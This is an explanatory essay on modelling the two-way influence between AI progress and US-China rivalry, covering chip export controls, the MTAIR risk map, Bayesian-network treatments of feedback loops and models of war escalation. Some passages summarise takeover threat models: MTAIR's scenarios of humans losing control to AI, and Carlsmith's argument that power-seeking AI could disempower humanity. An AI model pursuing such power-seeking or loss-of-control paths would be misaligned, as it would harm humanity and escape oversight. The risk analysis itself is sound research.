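# Modelling the two-way influence between AI development and geopolitical competition

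## How AI progress and rivalry between states affect each other

Artificial intelligence (AI) and geopolitical competition, the contest between states for power and security, act on each other. Progress in AI changes what states can do and what they fear from one another. Those fears in turn shape how much governments spend on AI, what technology they let other countries buy, and how long developers spend on safety. The main competitors are the United States and China, and how far apart they stand depends on the yardstick. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023. In computing power the gap looks far larger. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less of it in 2026 than its US rival Nvidia, by the estimate of Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia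 is Huawei?*

Researchers from several fields have tried to model this two-way influence formally, as a set of variables linked by arrows or equations. An arrow from one variable to another means that a change in the first causes a change in the second. Because AI progress and rivalry between states affect each other, the arrows form a loop, which some standard causal diagrams do not allow.

### From AI to relations between states

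Military advantage is the most familiar worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes analysts' fears that very capable AI might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts. Nobody has seen such an advantage yet, but policies that presuppose it are easy to find. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) links this step to growing concern about the use of AI in hacking and bioweapon design.

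Economic advantage works through a different channel. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes how Chinese factories' use of AI produces industrial data, which developers use to improve the models. Chinese companies may also carry data as an asset on their balance sheets. The commission argues that chip controls barely affect this process, since open models need less computing power to be useful on a factory floor.

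Fear that a rival will lead in AI can prompt governments to act before AI gives any country an advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When Trump travelled to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November 2026, PBS News' *A look at China's technology industry amid AI race with the U.S* (2026) listed technology and the AI race among the key pressure points between the two countries.

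Then there is dependence on chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. Chinese developers also lean on foreign chips that they rent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relies on the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The H100 began shipping in 2022 and now serves as the common unit for comparing AI hardware.)

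### From rivalry to AI

Rivalry between states affects AI progress most plainly through state funding. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. Hart writes for a small trade site, and the investment figure may well mix public and private money, so it is best taken as an indication of scale.

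The November 2026 export control rule requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to five countries besides the embargoed ones: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US officials see a higher risk in these five that someone will divert the chips elsewhere.

Rivalry also creates pressure to deploy AI quickly. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has said it is determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Rendall and colleagues explain why this pressure could make AI less safe. Building a powerful system is faster if its developer disregards safety, so a developer in a hurry has less time for safety research and a reason to move people and money away from it. Where several developers compete, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone.

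Finally, rivalry limits cooperation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, the US government and US AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut off Chinese firms' access to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of US models, which Chinese developers had used to train their own. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to also hamper joint research on safety and encourage secrecy. Their forecast is based on how races work, and these effects are harder to document than a blocked sale.

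### One loop, link by link

The US controls on chips can be studied more closely because much of their history is public. The US government barred Huawei from buying some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery in 2019 and later extended the ban to China in general. An analysis in the National Law Review dates the broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to 7 October 2022. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a further rule in November 2023 required a licence for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, and that officials confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied.

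The first link runs from these controls to Chinese investment. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have rushed to become self-sufficient since 2019. Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. Stan (2026), in *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump*, recounts that Ren, the company's founder, asked two American reporters to pass on his thanks to Trump. Fox News' *China's routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Huawei also received billions in Chinese government grants after the controls. The sequence is well documented, but how much of this money was spent because of the controls is an inference, since nobody can observe what Huawei would have spent without them. Ren also has an interest in making sanctions look futile.

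The second link, from investment to domestic chips, looks strong by some measures and weak by others. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would have 8% and Huawei about 50%. But the US government has kept Nvidia's best products out of this market, and market share does not measure how much computing power China has.

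Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could draw, and assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in all, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and about a twelfth of the foreign capacity that China reportedly rents.

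Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to the export controls. Satellite pictures cannot show that cause, but Somala and Bye give a mechanism, which is that the controls constrain Huawei's most important means of increasing output. If they are right, the controls slow Chinese chip production directly but also speed it up through investment. If a model includes only one of these effects, the modeller's choice of which to include will determine whether the controls appear to slow production or speed it up.

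The evidence is weakest for the third link, back to US policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. It capped shipments at half the number that the seller had shipped to US customers. The bureau, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, gave reasons for the change, chiefly US leadership in AI, but did not mention Chinese chips. Huawei's progress may have contributed, and Huang had argued in public for competing in China, but its influence on this decision is an inference. A neighbouring clause in the regulations does allow foreign competition to affect controls, by providing for case-by-case review where a foreign-made product performs the same function. By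 the time the US eased its policy on the H200, the Chinese government had already switched to encouraging domestic chips.

The bureau did state its reason for the November 2026 rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) quotes it as saying that the rule should stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The best-documented feedback on US policy is therefore through evasion, since controls made renting attractive and the renting led to more controls.

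### The vocabulary of loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to where it started. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that set it off, while a balancing loop counteracts it. The rented chips case is a reinforcing loop, because tighter controls led to evasion, which led to even tighter controls.

If controls raise investment in Chinese chip production, and investment raises output, the type of loop depends on how US officials respond. If they conclude that the controls now only lose sales for American firms, they relax them, and the loop is balancing. If they see a growing threat, they tighten them, and the loop is reinforcing. The public argument is mostly about the first possibility. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* defends the controls by arguing that Huawei cannot catch up, and that three million H200s would give China more computing power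 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huang thought that Chinese competitors had already become "giants". The two sides could agree that controls lose their value as Chinese chips improve and still disagree about how good and how plentiful those chips are. Performance estimates differ, with some analysts rating Huawei's Ascend 950 as roughly comparable to the H200 and Stan putting it at about half the performance of the older H100.

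Delay is the time between a cause and its effect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a directory of data centres, reports that the land was cleared in October 2023 and the first building opened twenty months later, in June 2025. Another building should open in early 2028. An official who judged the controls by what stood at Horinger in 2025 would have been judging decisions from 2023. Memory chips show the same lag on a larger scale. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. Delays also affect stability, meaning whether a system settles down again after a disturbance.

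A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. The computing power installed at Horinger is a stock. It grew from 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 to 81,000 in August, a flow of roughly 12,000 a month. An export control can stop the flow of new chips, but chips already installed keep working, so even a complete ban takes time to alter the balance between two countries.

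A model explains its endogenous variables, while exogenous ones come from outside and nothing in the model affects them. Chinese investment is endogenous in the loop above. The obvious exogenous event is Huang's resignation, days before the November rule, after reports of an affair with a Chinese business associate. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which called the rule "long-awaited" but also saw the affair as influencing the administration's policies. On that reading, the scandal affected the rule's timing more than its content. The scandal was also partly endogenous, because the same reports concerned chip deals worth $12 billion. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, and there would be little point in sending them there indirectly without export controls. Whoever builds the model therefore has to choose which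 events to treat as exogenous.

### Is there a race?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing each other to artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most cognitive tasks, and to the superintelligence that might follow. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They argue that even the US government has not raced consistently, since it repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

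The Commerce Department's action in November has already made that last piece of evidence out of date. The other evidence is limited too, because a secret programme would leave little public trace. The Chinese computing targets and Ren's prediction that China will overtake the United States in chips support the opposite view. But a government can want its own chips, and AI in its factories, without planning to build a superintelligence, and much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both aims.

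Governments act on what they believe about each other, so the facts matter less for policy than one would hope. AI is hard to count, unlike missiles or aircraft, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same rival and reach different conclusions. If American officials believe that China is racing, they have a reason to cut regulation and restrict chip sales to China. Chinese officials may then feel compelled to race too, making the original belief true. Rendall and colleagues relay a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. A model therefore needs separate variables for the actual gap between two countries and the gap each perceives, because it cannot represent a race that starts by mistake using the actual gap alone.

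Anyone who models how AI progress and rivalry between states affect each other has to make three choices. The first is which causal links to include. A model in which AI progress affects fear but fear doesn't affect AI progress treats export controls as outside events rather than responses to fear. The second is whether and how to close the loop. The modeller can draw a true cycle, carry one year's results into the next, or leave the reader to work out the return effect. The third is where to get the numbers. For the chip loop, satellite images and sales estimates supply some of them, with wide margins of error. No one has measured how strongly Huawei's output influences Commerce Department decisions, so a modeller who needs a number for that link has to assume one or ask an expert.

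## A map of AI risk without loops: the MTAIR project

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to map the debate about catastrophic risk from AI as a single network of linked claims. Rivalry between states plays a small part in the network, mainly as a race that might bring powerful AI sooner. The network contains no loops, as its designers acknowledged. They also described much of what they had left out, so their work shows what happens to a feedback loop when the modelling method cannot represent one.

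### From a diagram to software

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped the main hypotheses in the debate over AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Their map showed the "cruxes", the questions on which people's conclusions depend. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced a successor that would turn such a map into software that could accept probabilities. Manheim led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and the team published a series of posts and then a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

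The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. The left side covers the inputs, which are progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience, analogies such as human evolution, and a module called "Race to HLMI". The middle covers how HLMI might arrive, how abruptly it might improve afterwards, whether a trained system might develop goals of its own, and whether safety research would succeed in time. The right side covers the catastrophes, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, one of MTAIR's posts, divides into two groups. In the first, a project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to neutralise any opposition, and misuses it or loses control of its AI. In the second, nobody gains such an advantage,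 but people gradually or suddenly lose control to many AI systems, or competition destroys most of what they value.

The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for visual models. An arrow from one variable to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second. The first need not cause the second, and sometimes the causation runs the other way. For example, the number of breakthroughs still needed affects the date of HLMI, but *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, another of the posts, has an arrow from the date to the number, because an early date would suggest that few breakthroughs remain.

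Formally, the map is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which no path of arrows returns to its starting point. Analytica draws a two-headed arrow between two modules wherever one contains a copy of a variable from the other, even if the influence runs only one way, so the two-headed arrows in some of the diagrams don't indicate feedback.

The team planned to add numbers later. It would collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and calculate the chance of each catastrophe by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn values. It also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts, to lower confidence in the results as a whole.

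The team wanted to know whether experts understood the questions in the same way before asking them for probabilities. An average date for HLMI means little if each respondent has a different machine in mind. The team began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology in which participants group cards labelled with terms from the field and explain their choices. By late 2021 it had tried this only on its own members and had not worked out how to summarise the results. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later work from the project, put numbers into a model. It used a separate distribution for the spread of expert opinion, because estimates in this field vary far more than meteorologists' forecasts of rain.

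### Where the loops went

MTAIR quantifies the influence of rivalry on AI. An HLMI project's available computing power equals its budget divided by the price of computing. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project of 2021, follows the recent upward trend for some years and then grows with the world economy. If companies race, the budget rises until its share of world output resembles what technology firms spend on research and development. If a government launches a large project, the budget reaches about 1% of the richest country's output, as in the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. The team thought such a project particularly likely if major governments were racing.

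A race also affects who ends up with the technology. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* links a race to greater secrecy, which makes it harder for laggards to catch up by imitation, and to a greater chance that the leaders absorb or eliminate the laggards.

The map also includes the opposite influence, from AI to rivalry, but only as an end point. Faster growth after HLMI widens the leader's advantage and makes a decisive one more likely. Governments can prevent a project from gaining that much power. In the outcome the team calls "Extreme Moloch", AI does what its users want, but competition among those users uses up most of the potential value. The race at the start of the map affects the budget, which affects when HLMI arrives, but because the graph is acyclic, none of these later results can change the race. In the model, a government that sees its rival pulling ahead cannot respond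 by spending more. MTAIR could represent any single step in the history of the chip controls, but not a sequence in which controls lead to evasion and evasion leads to more controls.

The team treated recursive improvement differently. More capable AI does better AI research, which produces still more capable AI, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes this as a positive feedback loop. In the network, however, it is one yes-or-no variable, "Intelligence Explosion". For the software route, the answer is yes if HLMI arrives and three conditions hold:

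- further improvements do not become steeply harder;
- there is no ceiling just above human level;
- progress depends mainly on earlier gains in intelligence, rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

A second route is through hardware. Machines design better chips, which increases the number of machines designing chips. In both cases the team worked out the loop's consequences in words and put only the conclusion in the model.

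That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it has drawbacks. Hardware growth and software growth might each fizzle out separately but explode in combination, and the team conceded that the model did not capture this possibility. A yes-or-no variable also cannot represent pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the time it takes to go round the loop as pivotal but neglected. It also notes that AI is already increasingly helping with AI research, whereas MTAIR's variable covers only what happens after HLMI.

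Two more loops are missing from the network altogether. AI that falls short of HLMI could raise economic output, and so budgets. Spending on hardware could also lower its price, through economies of scale and experience, and so affect later spending. The team thought both loops worth considering but explained that an acyclic model handles feedback poorly, and did not try to model either one over time. The hardware module calculates a separate figure for each year, but one year's progress in AI has no effect on the next year's budget.

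### Why a Bayesian network has to be acyclic

A Bayesian network is a DAG in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes, known as its parents. Multiplying the right entries from these tables gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million possible combinations, too many for anyone to judge the probability of each. With this factorisation, an expert needs to consider only one variable and its parents at a time.

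The result is a probability distribution only if the products for all the combinations add up to 1, as they always do in a DAG. The variables in a DAG can be listed so that each comes after its parents. The last variable is not a parent of any other, so it appears in only one factor. That factor adds up to 1 over the variable's possible values and drops out of the sum. The same then applies to the next-to-last variable, and so on up the list. In a loop, every variable is a parent of another, so there is no last variable from which to start the argument.

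A two-variable example makes the failure concrete. Let A stand for fast AI progress and T for high tension between two states. An expert who believes that each encourages the other gives four (invented) answers: P(A|T) = 0.8, P(A|not T) = 0.4, P(T|A) = 0.7 and P(T|not A) = 0.3. The factorisation then gives these products:

| State of the world | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, high tension | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
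| Fast progress, low tension | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Slow progress, high tension | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Slow progress, low tension | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 1.16. Dividing each by 1.16 would bring the total down to 1, but the result would no longer match what the expert said. P(A|T) would be 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, instead of 0.8, and P(T|not A) would be 0.125 instead of 0.3.

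No other calculation can rescue these four answers either. The odds of fast progress are 0.8/0.2 = 4 when tension is high and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 when it is low, so high tension multiplies the odds by 6. In the other direction, the odds of high tension are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 with fast progress and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 without it, a ratio of 5.44. In any joint distribution these two odds ratios have to be equal, because both reduce to the same expression:

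P(A and T) × P(neither) ÷ [P(A without T) × P(T without A)]

Since 6 is not 5.44, no joint distribution has these conditional probabilities.

The incorrect total and the mismatched ratios are separate problems. If the expert had given 0.28 instead of 0.3 as the last answer, both ratios would be 6 and a joint distribution would exist, with a probability of about 0.62 for A and 0.54 for T. The four products would still add up to 1.17, because on a loop the factorisation counts the association between A and T twice, even if the expert is consistent.

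### Asking experts about both directions

Three numbers are enough to fix the joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables. An expert who answers questions about both directions supplies four, and the fourth will agree with the others only by luck, because nobody can judge the chance of international tension to within two percentage points. Anyone who runs such a survey should therefore decide in advance how to handle contradictions, for example by asking for three numbers and deriving the fourth, or by using the fourth to check how rough the answers are.

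An expert's answers can contradict each other without being mistaken, because they may refer to different times. When considering how tension affects AI progress, the expert probably thinks of the spending that follows a crisis, and when considering the reverse effect, of the alarm that follows a breakthrough. The contradiction disappears once each variable has a date.

A second ambiguity is whether fast AI progress is merely observed or is brought about. P(T|A) covers every reason why fast progress and high tension might go together, including the possibility that tension caused the progress. If the question is how likely high tension would be if something other than tension sped up AI, the answer should exclude that possibility. Answers to such causal questions do not have to satisfy the odds-ratio rule. MTAIR's arrows are evidential, so its experts would have had to judge P(T|A) with all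 of these reasons included, which seems harder. A questionnaire about a loop needs to give dates and specify which of the two meanings applies.

### Ways of putting the loop back

The simplest repair is to delete an arrow. If the modeller deletes the arrow from T to A and fixes the probability of A at 0.4, the expert's figure for low tension, the probability of T is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. This requires three judgements and no assumption about delays.

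Time-slicing keeps both arrows by drawing each variable once per period, so fast progress (A) and tension (T) each depend on the other's value in the previous year. If both are absent in year 0, the probabilities in year 1 are 0.40 for A and 0.30 for T. A year later they are 0.52 and 0.46, and they eventually settle at about 0.62 and 0.55, whatever the starting point. The loop is reinforcing, but each step passes on only 0.4 of a change, so the effect dies away. Compared with the cut model, the loop adds 22 percentage points to A and 9 to T.

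Even with a better estimate of A, the cut model would give the wrong result for a change of policy. An expert who already had the loop in mind might have set A at 0.62 instead of 0.4, and the cut model would then give 0.55 for T, the same as time-slicing. But if a treaty lowered both probabilities of high tension by 10 points, to 0.6 and 0.2, the two models would differ. In the cut model, T falls by exactly 10 points and A does not move, because the deleted arrow is the one through which diplomacy could affect AI. In the time-sliced model, T falls by 12 points and A by 5, because calmer relations slow AI progress, which calms relations a little more.

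Time-slicing in this simple form makes fast progress and high tension statistically independent within any given year, which hardly anyone who believes in the loop would accept. This year's progress depends on last year's tension, which depends on progress the year before. This year's tension likewise depends on last year's progress, but that belongs to a separate chain, and the two chains share no variables. The modeller can link them by letting each variable also depend on its own past, since tense relations tend to stay tense.

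The result is a dynamic Bayesian network, which consists of one network for the first period and another for the step from each period to the next, repeated as often as the modeller needs. A now has two parents, last year's A and last year's T, so its table needs four probabilities instead of two. T also needs four, and the starting values add two more. The total is ten judgements, compared with three for the cut model. Ten are enough only if the strength of each influence stays the same from year to year. In a larger network of yes-or-no variables, adding an arrow to each variable from its own past doubles the size of every table.

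In principle, the numbers could come from data instead of experts. *Learning Dynamic Bayesian Networks from Data* (Kungurtsev, Idlahcen and colleagues, 2024) explains how to estimate them from many recorded trajectories of the same system. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI has produced only one short trajectory, so most of the numbers would still have to come from judgement.

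The length of a period is also an important assumption. *Indirect Causes, Dependencies and Causality in Bayesian Networks*, a thesis from the University of Lübeck, shows that removing cycles by spreading them over time also removes indirect influences within a period, which forces the modeller towards infinitely short periods. If a new export control leads Chinese firms to rent chips abroad by spring and the US government closes that route by autumn, yearly periods cannot represent the sequence. Monthly periods can, but then experts have to estimate how much one month's AI progress affects the next month's tension, which is not how most people think about foreign policy. The choice also determines the speed of the loop. Both probabilities in the numerical example come within a percentage point of their final values after five periods, which could mean five months or five years.

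A feedback node is a lighter alternative. The modeller keeps the single-period acyclic network unchanged and adds one variable that carries an outcome from one period to the next, in this case tension. Tension inherited from the previous year affects AI progress, which affects tension in the current year. After each run, the modeller copies the resulting probability of high tension into the feedback node and runs the network again.

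| Year | Time-slicing: A | Time-slicing: T | Feedback node: A | Feedback node: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Eventually | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The first run gives the same result as cutting the arrow, so the cut model is equivalent to a feedback model run once. Both methods end at the same values, but the feedback node reaches them sooner because only one of the two arrows has a delay. The modeller has to decide which arrow to delay. The only other judgements needed are a starting value for the new node, a table for whatever it affects, and the number of runs. If several nodes carry over between runs, such as tension, budgets and stocks of chips, copying their probabilities one at a time loses their tendency to be high together. Still, a node for alarm at a rival's progress, leading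 into the race module, would have given MTAIR a rough version of the missing loop with little extra work.

A cyclic structural model gives each variable an equation that combines its causes with a chance term, and the modeller solves all the equations at once. The model needs no time periods or delays, but the modeller has to assume that the loop settles before anything else changes. That is a strong assumption about a rivalry in which a chip factory takes years to build.

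The equations may also have more than one solution. The expert's answers fit a world in which AI progress is fast regardless of tension in 40% of cases, slow regardless in 20%, and follows tension in the other 40%. Tension is high regardless of AI progress in 30% of cases, low regardless in 30%, and follows AI progress in 40%. If the two chance terms are independent, each variable follows the other in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). In those cases, fast progress with high tension and slow progress with low tension are both solutions, and the equations don't determine which one holds. Depending on how the modeller settles these cases, the probability of fast progress (A) ranges from 0.52 to 0.68 and that of high tension (T) from 0.46 to 0.62.

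So besides the four conditional probabilities, a cyclic model needs assumptions about the chance terms and at least one more judgement about which state prevails when both are possible. But a similar ambiguity exists in reality, when a race starts by mistake.

### Automating the map

In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to use language models to do what the MTAIR team had done by hand. Meyer estimates that formalising a single argument took 200 to 400 hours of expert work, which is too slow for a field where influential new arguments appear monthly. Meyer also says MTAIR gathered probabilities through structured expert interviews, which goes further than the team's own account of its elicitation work in 2021.

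Meyer's chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* argues that the effects of AI policy spread through technical, institutional and social levels with intricate feedback loops. A technical standard might change what researchers have an incentive to work on, which shifts AI development and then the competition between developers. Meyer lists the ability to model such loops among the requirements for any new method, and argues that Bayesian networks with automated extraction meet every requirement.

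The software does not match this claim. As Meyer explains in the chapter *AMTAIR*, a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude first reads a text and writes an outline of its causal claims, with each effect above its causes. A second pass adds probabilities, and a program turns the result into a Bayesian network. In the prompt for the first pass, Meyer tells the language model to capture feedback loops "though they must be represented as DAGs", and later to ensure that no cycles exist. The prompt gives no method for doing this, such as dating the variables or adding a feedback node, so the language model has to choose which arrow to drop.

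Meyer acknowledges that different runs on the same text can produce different structures. With the two-variable example, a run that drops the arrow from T to A and fixes A at 0.4 gives 0.46 for high tension. A run that drops the other arrow and fixes T at 0.3 gives 0.30 for high tension and 0.52 for fast progress. The two networks would differ by 16 points on tension although they came from the same text and the same probabilities. Comparing several runs might at least reveal that the text contained a loop. (Merging them would be risky, since graphs that are acyclic separately can form a loop when combined.)

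Redundant numbers can contradict each other even in a model without loops. Meyer's format stores the overall probability of each variable alongside the conditional probabilities, which already determine it. In the thesis's introductory example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, the overall probability is 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass. The conditional tables imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and about 0.45 for wet grass, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. The error does not affect the network, which needs only the conditional tables, but the extraction did not detect it. Meyer leaves detecting such inconsistencies to a future version.

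The main test of Meyer's software used Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI systems might seek power and disempower humanity. The software turned the argument into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows. This is a fairly easy case for a DAG because the argument runs mostly one way, from the incentives to build such systems, through their deployment, to catastrophe. Competitive pressure appears as a reason to deploy unsafe systems, much as the race in MTAIR appears as a reason to spend. A text about how two governments react to each other would be a harder test. Adding those reactions by time-slicing would also make the calculations harder. Meyer expects exact calculation to be quick for networks of fewer than 20 variables and to give way to approximate methods above 50, and ten yearly copies of the Carlsmith network would contain 230.

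## Multiplying probabilities along a path from small wars to great-power war

A modeller can follow one path through a network instead of filling in the whole network. Each step on the path has a probability given the steps before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of reaching the end. The method comes from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree branches forward from an initial fault, while a fault tree works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it.

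Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) used the method to study war in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Most research on AI and war concerns direct conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues asked whether other conflicts, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states, are much less important as a source of catastrophe or come within a factor of ten of great-power conflict. "Small" describes only who fights these wars, so the category includes Russia's war in Ukraine. Small wars might lead to catastrophe through great-power war, mass-casualty terrorism or loss of control over AI. The factor of ten is a threshold that motivates the inquiry. The paper doesn't measure the ratio, because it contains no estimate of the risk of great-power war.

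### Model A: a small war spreads

The first of the two models of great-power war follows a single conflict as it grows:

Great-power wars = conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

- The conflict rate is how often small wars break out that could plausibly draw in great powers, because of their location, resources, alliances or an old rivalry.
- The involvement rate is the share of those wars in which great powers back opposing sides. As a guide, Kempkey and colleagues cite studies in which allies acted on 23–30% of all treaty obligations, but on about 75% of specific military commitments.
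- The escalation rate is the share of these cases that move towards a direct confrontation between the great powers.
- The de-escalation rate is the share of confrontations that diplomacy or restraint ends in time. It has its own factor because strong pressure and strong restraint can coexist, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Kempkey and colleagues write the left side of the equation as the probability of great-power war given a small war, but that probability would be the product of the last three factors alone. Multiplying by the conflict rate as well gives an expected number of great-power wars per year or decade.

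The obvious test is the Cold War, which had dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high throughout and that de-escalation kept succeeding, sometimes barely. For example, US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. But a low escalation rate would explain the absence of superpower war equally well, because we can observe only the product of two probabilities: that a proxy war escalates, and that de-escalation then fails. Even that product is uncertain. If there were 40 proxy wars (an assumed figure) and each had a 7% chance of leading to superpower war, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

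The best available figure for escalation comes from the political scientist Paul Huth, who studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. He found that the commitment failed to deter the adversary 41.4% of the time. This is slightly different from the probability of escalation to great-power war, because an attack on an ally is not yet a clash between great powers.

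Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to change all three later factors in ways that make great-power war more likely. It makes involvement cheaper and easier to deny, autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and disinformation makes it harder to negotiate a way out. They also point out that involvement and escalation may be inversely related, since a patron that gets more deeply involved may take more care to hide its role. Multiplication still works if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but it goes wrong when someone changes one factor without adjusting the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheap drones raise the chance of involvement from 20% to 30%, but the new involvement is so covert that the chance of escalation falls from 10% to 7%. The product of the two rises only from 2% to 2.1%.

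### Model B: small wars raise the background risk

A small war can also make great powers more dangerous to each other without spreading:

Great-power wars = instability effect × baseline crisis rate × rate of escalation from crisis to war

The baseline crisis rate is how often great powers would confront each other if small wars had no effect, and the last factor is the share of those crises that end in war. The instability effect is a multiplier, with 1.0 meaning that small wars make no difference. If great powers had a 10% chance of a crisis each year and 2% of crises led to war (both figures are invented), an instability effect of 1.5 would raise the annual risk of war from 0.2% to 0.3%.

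Kempkey and colleagues assess only the multiplier and take the other two factors as given. They suggest calibrating these from existing research, including a database of 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. Those crises happened when small wars were common, so a baseline taken from them already includes some of the instability that the multiplier is supposed to add.

The multiplier covers political effects, such as lost trust and shifting alliances, and military effects, chiefly an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson used a pair of equations to describe the action and reaction in an arms race, but Model B combines the action and reaction into a single number.

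### The arms-race pathway

The military pathway starts with battlefield testing. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister. Russia's Lancet drones use Nvidia modules to recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Kempkey and colleagues report that the war has cut development cycles from years to months.

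The technology then spreads. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia tests Iranian drone designs in Ukraine, and the lessons improve weapons that Iran later gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

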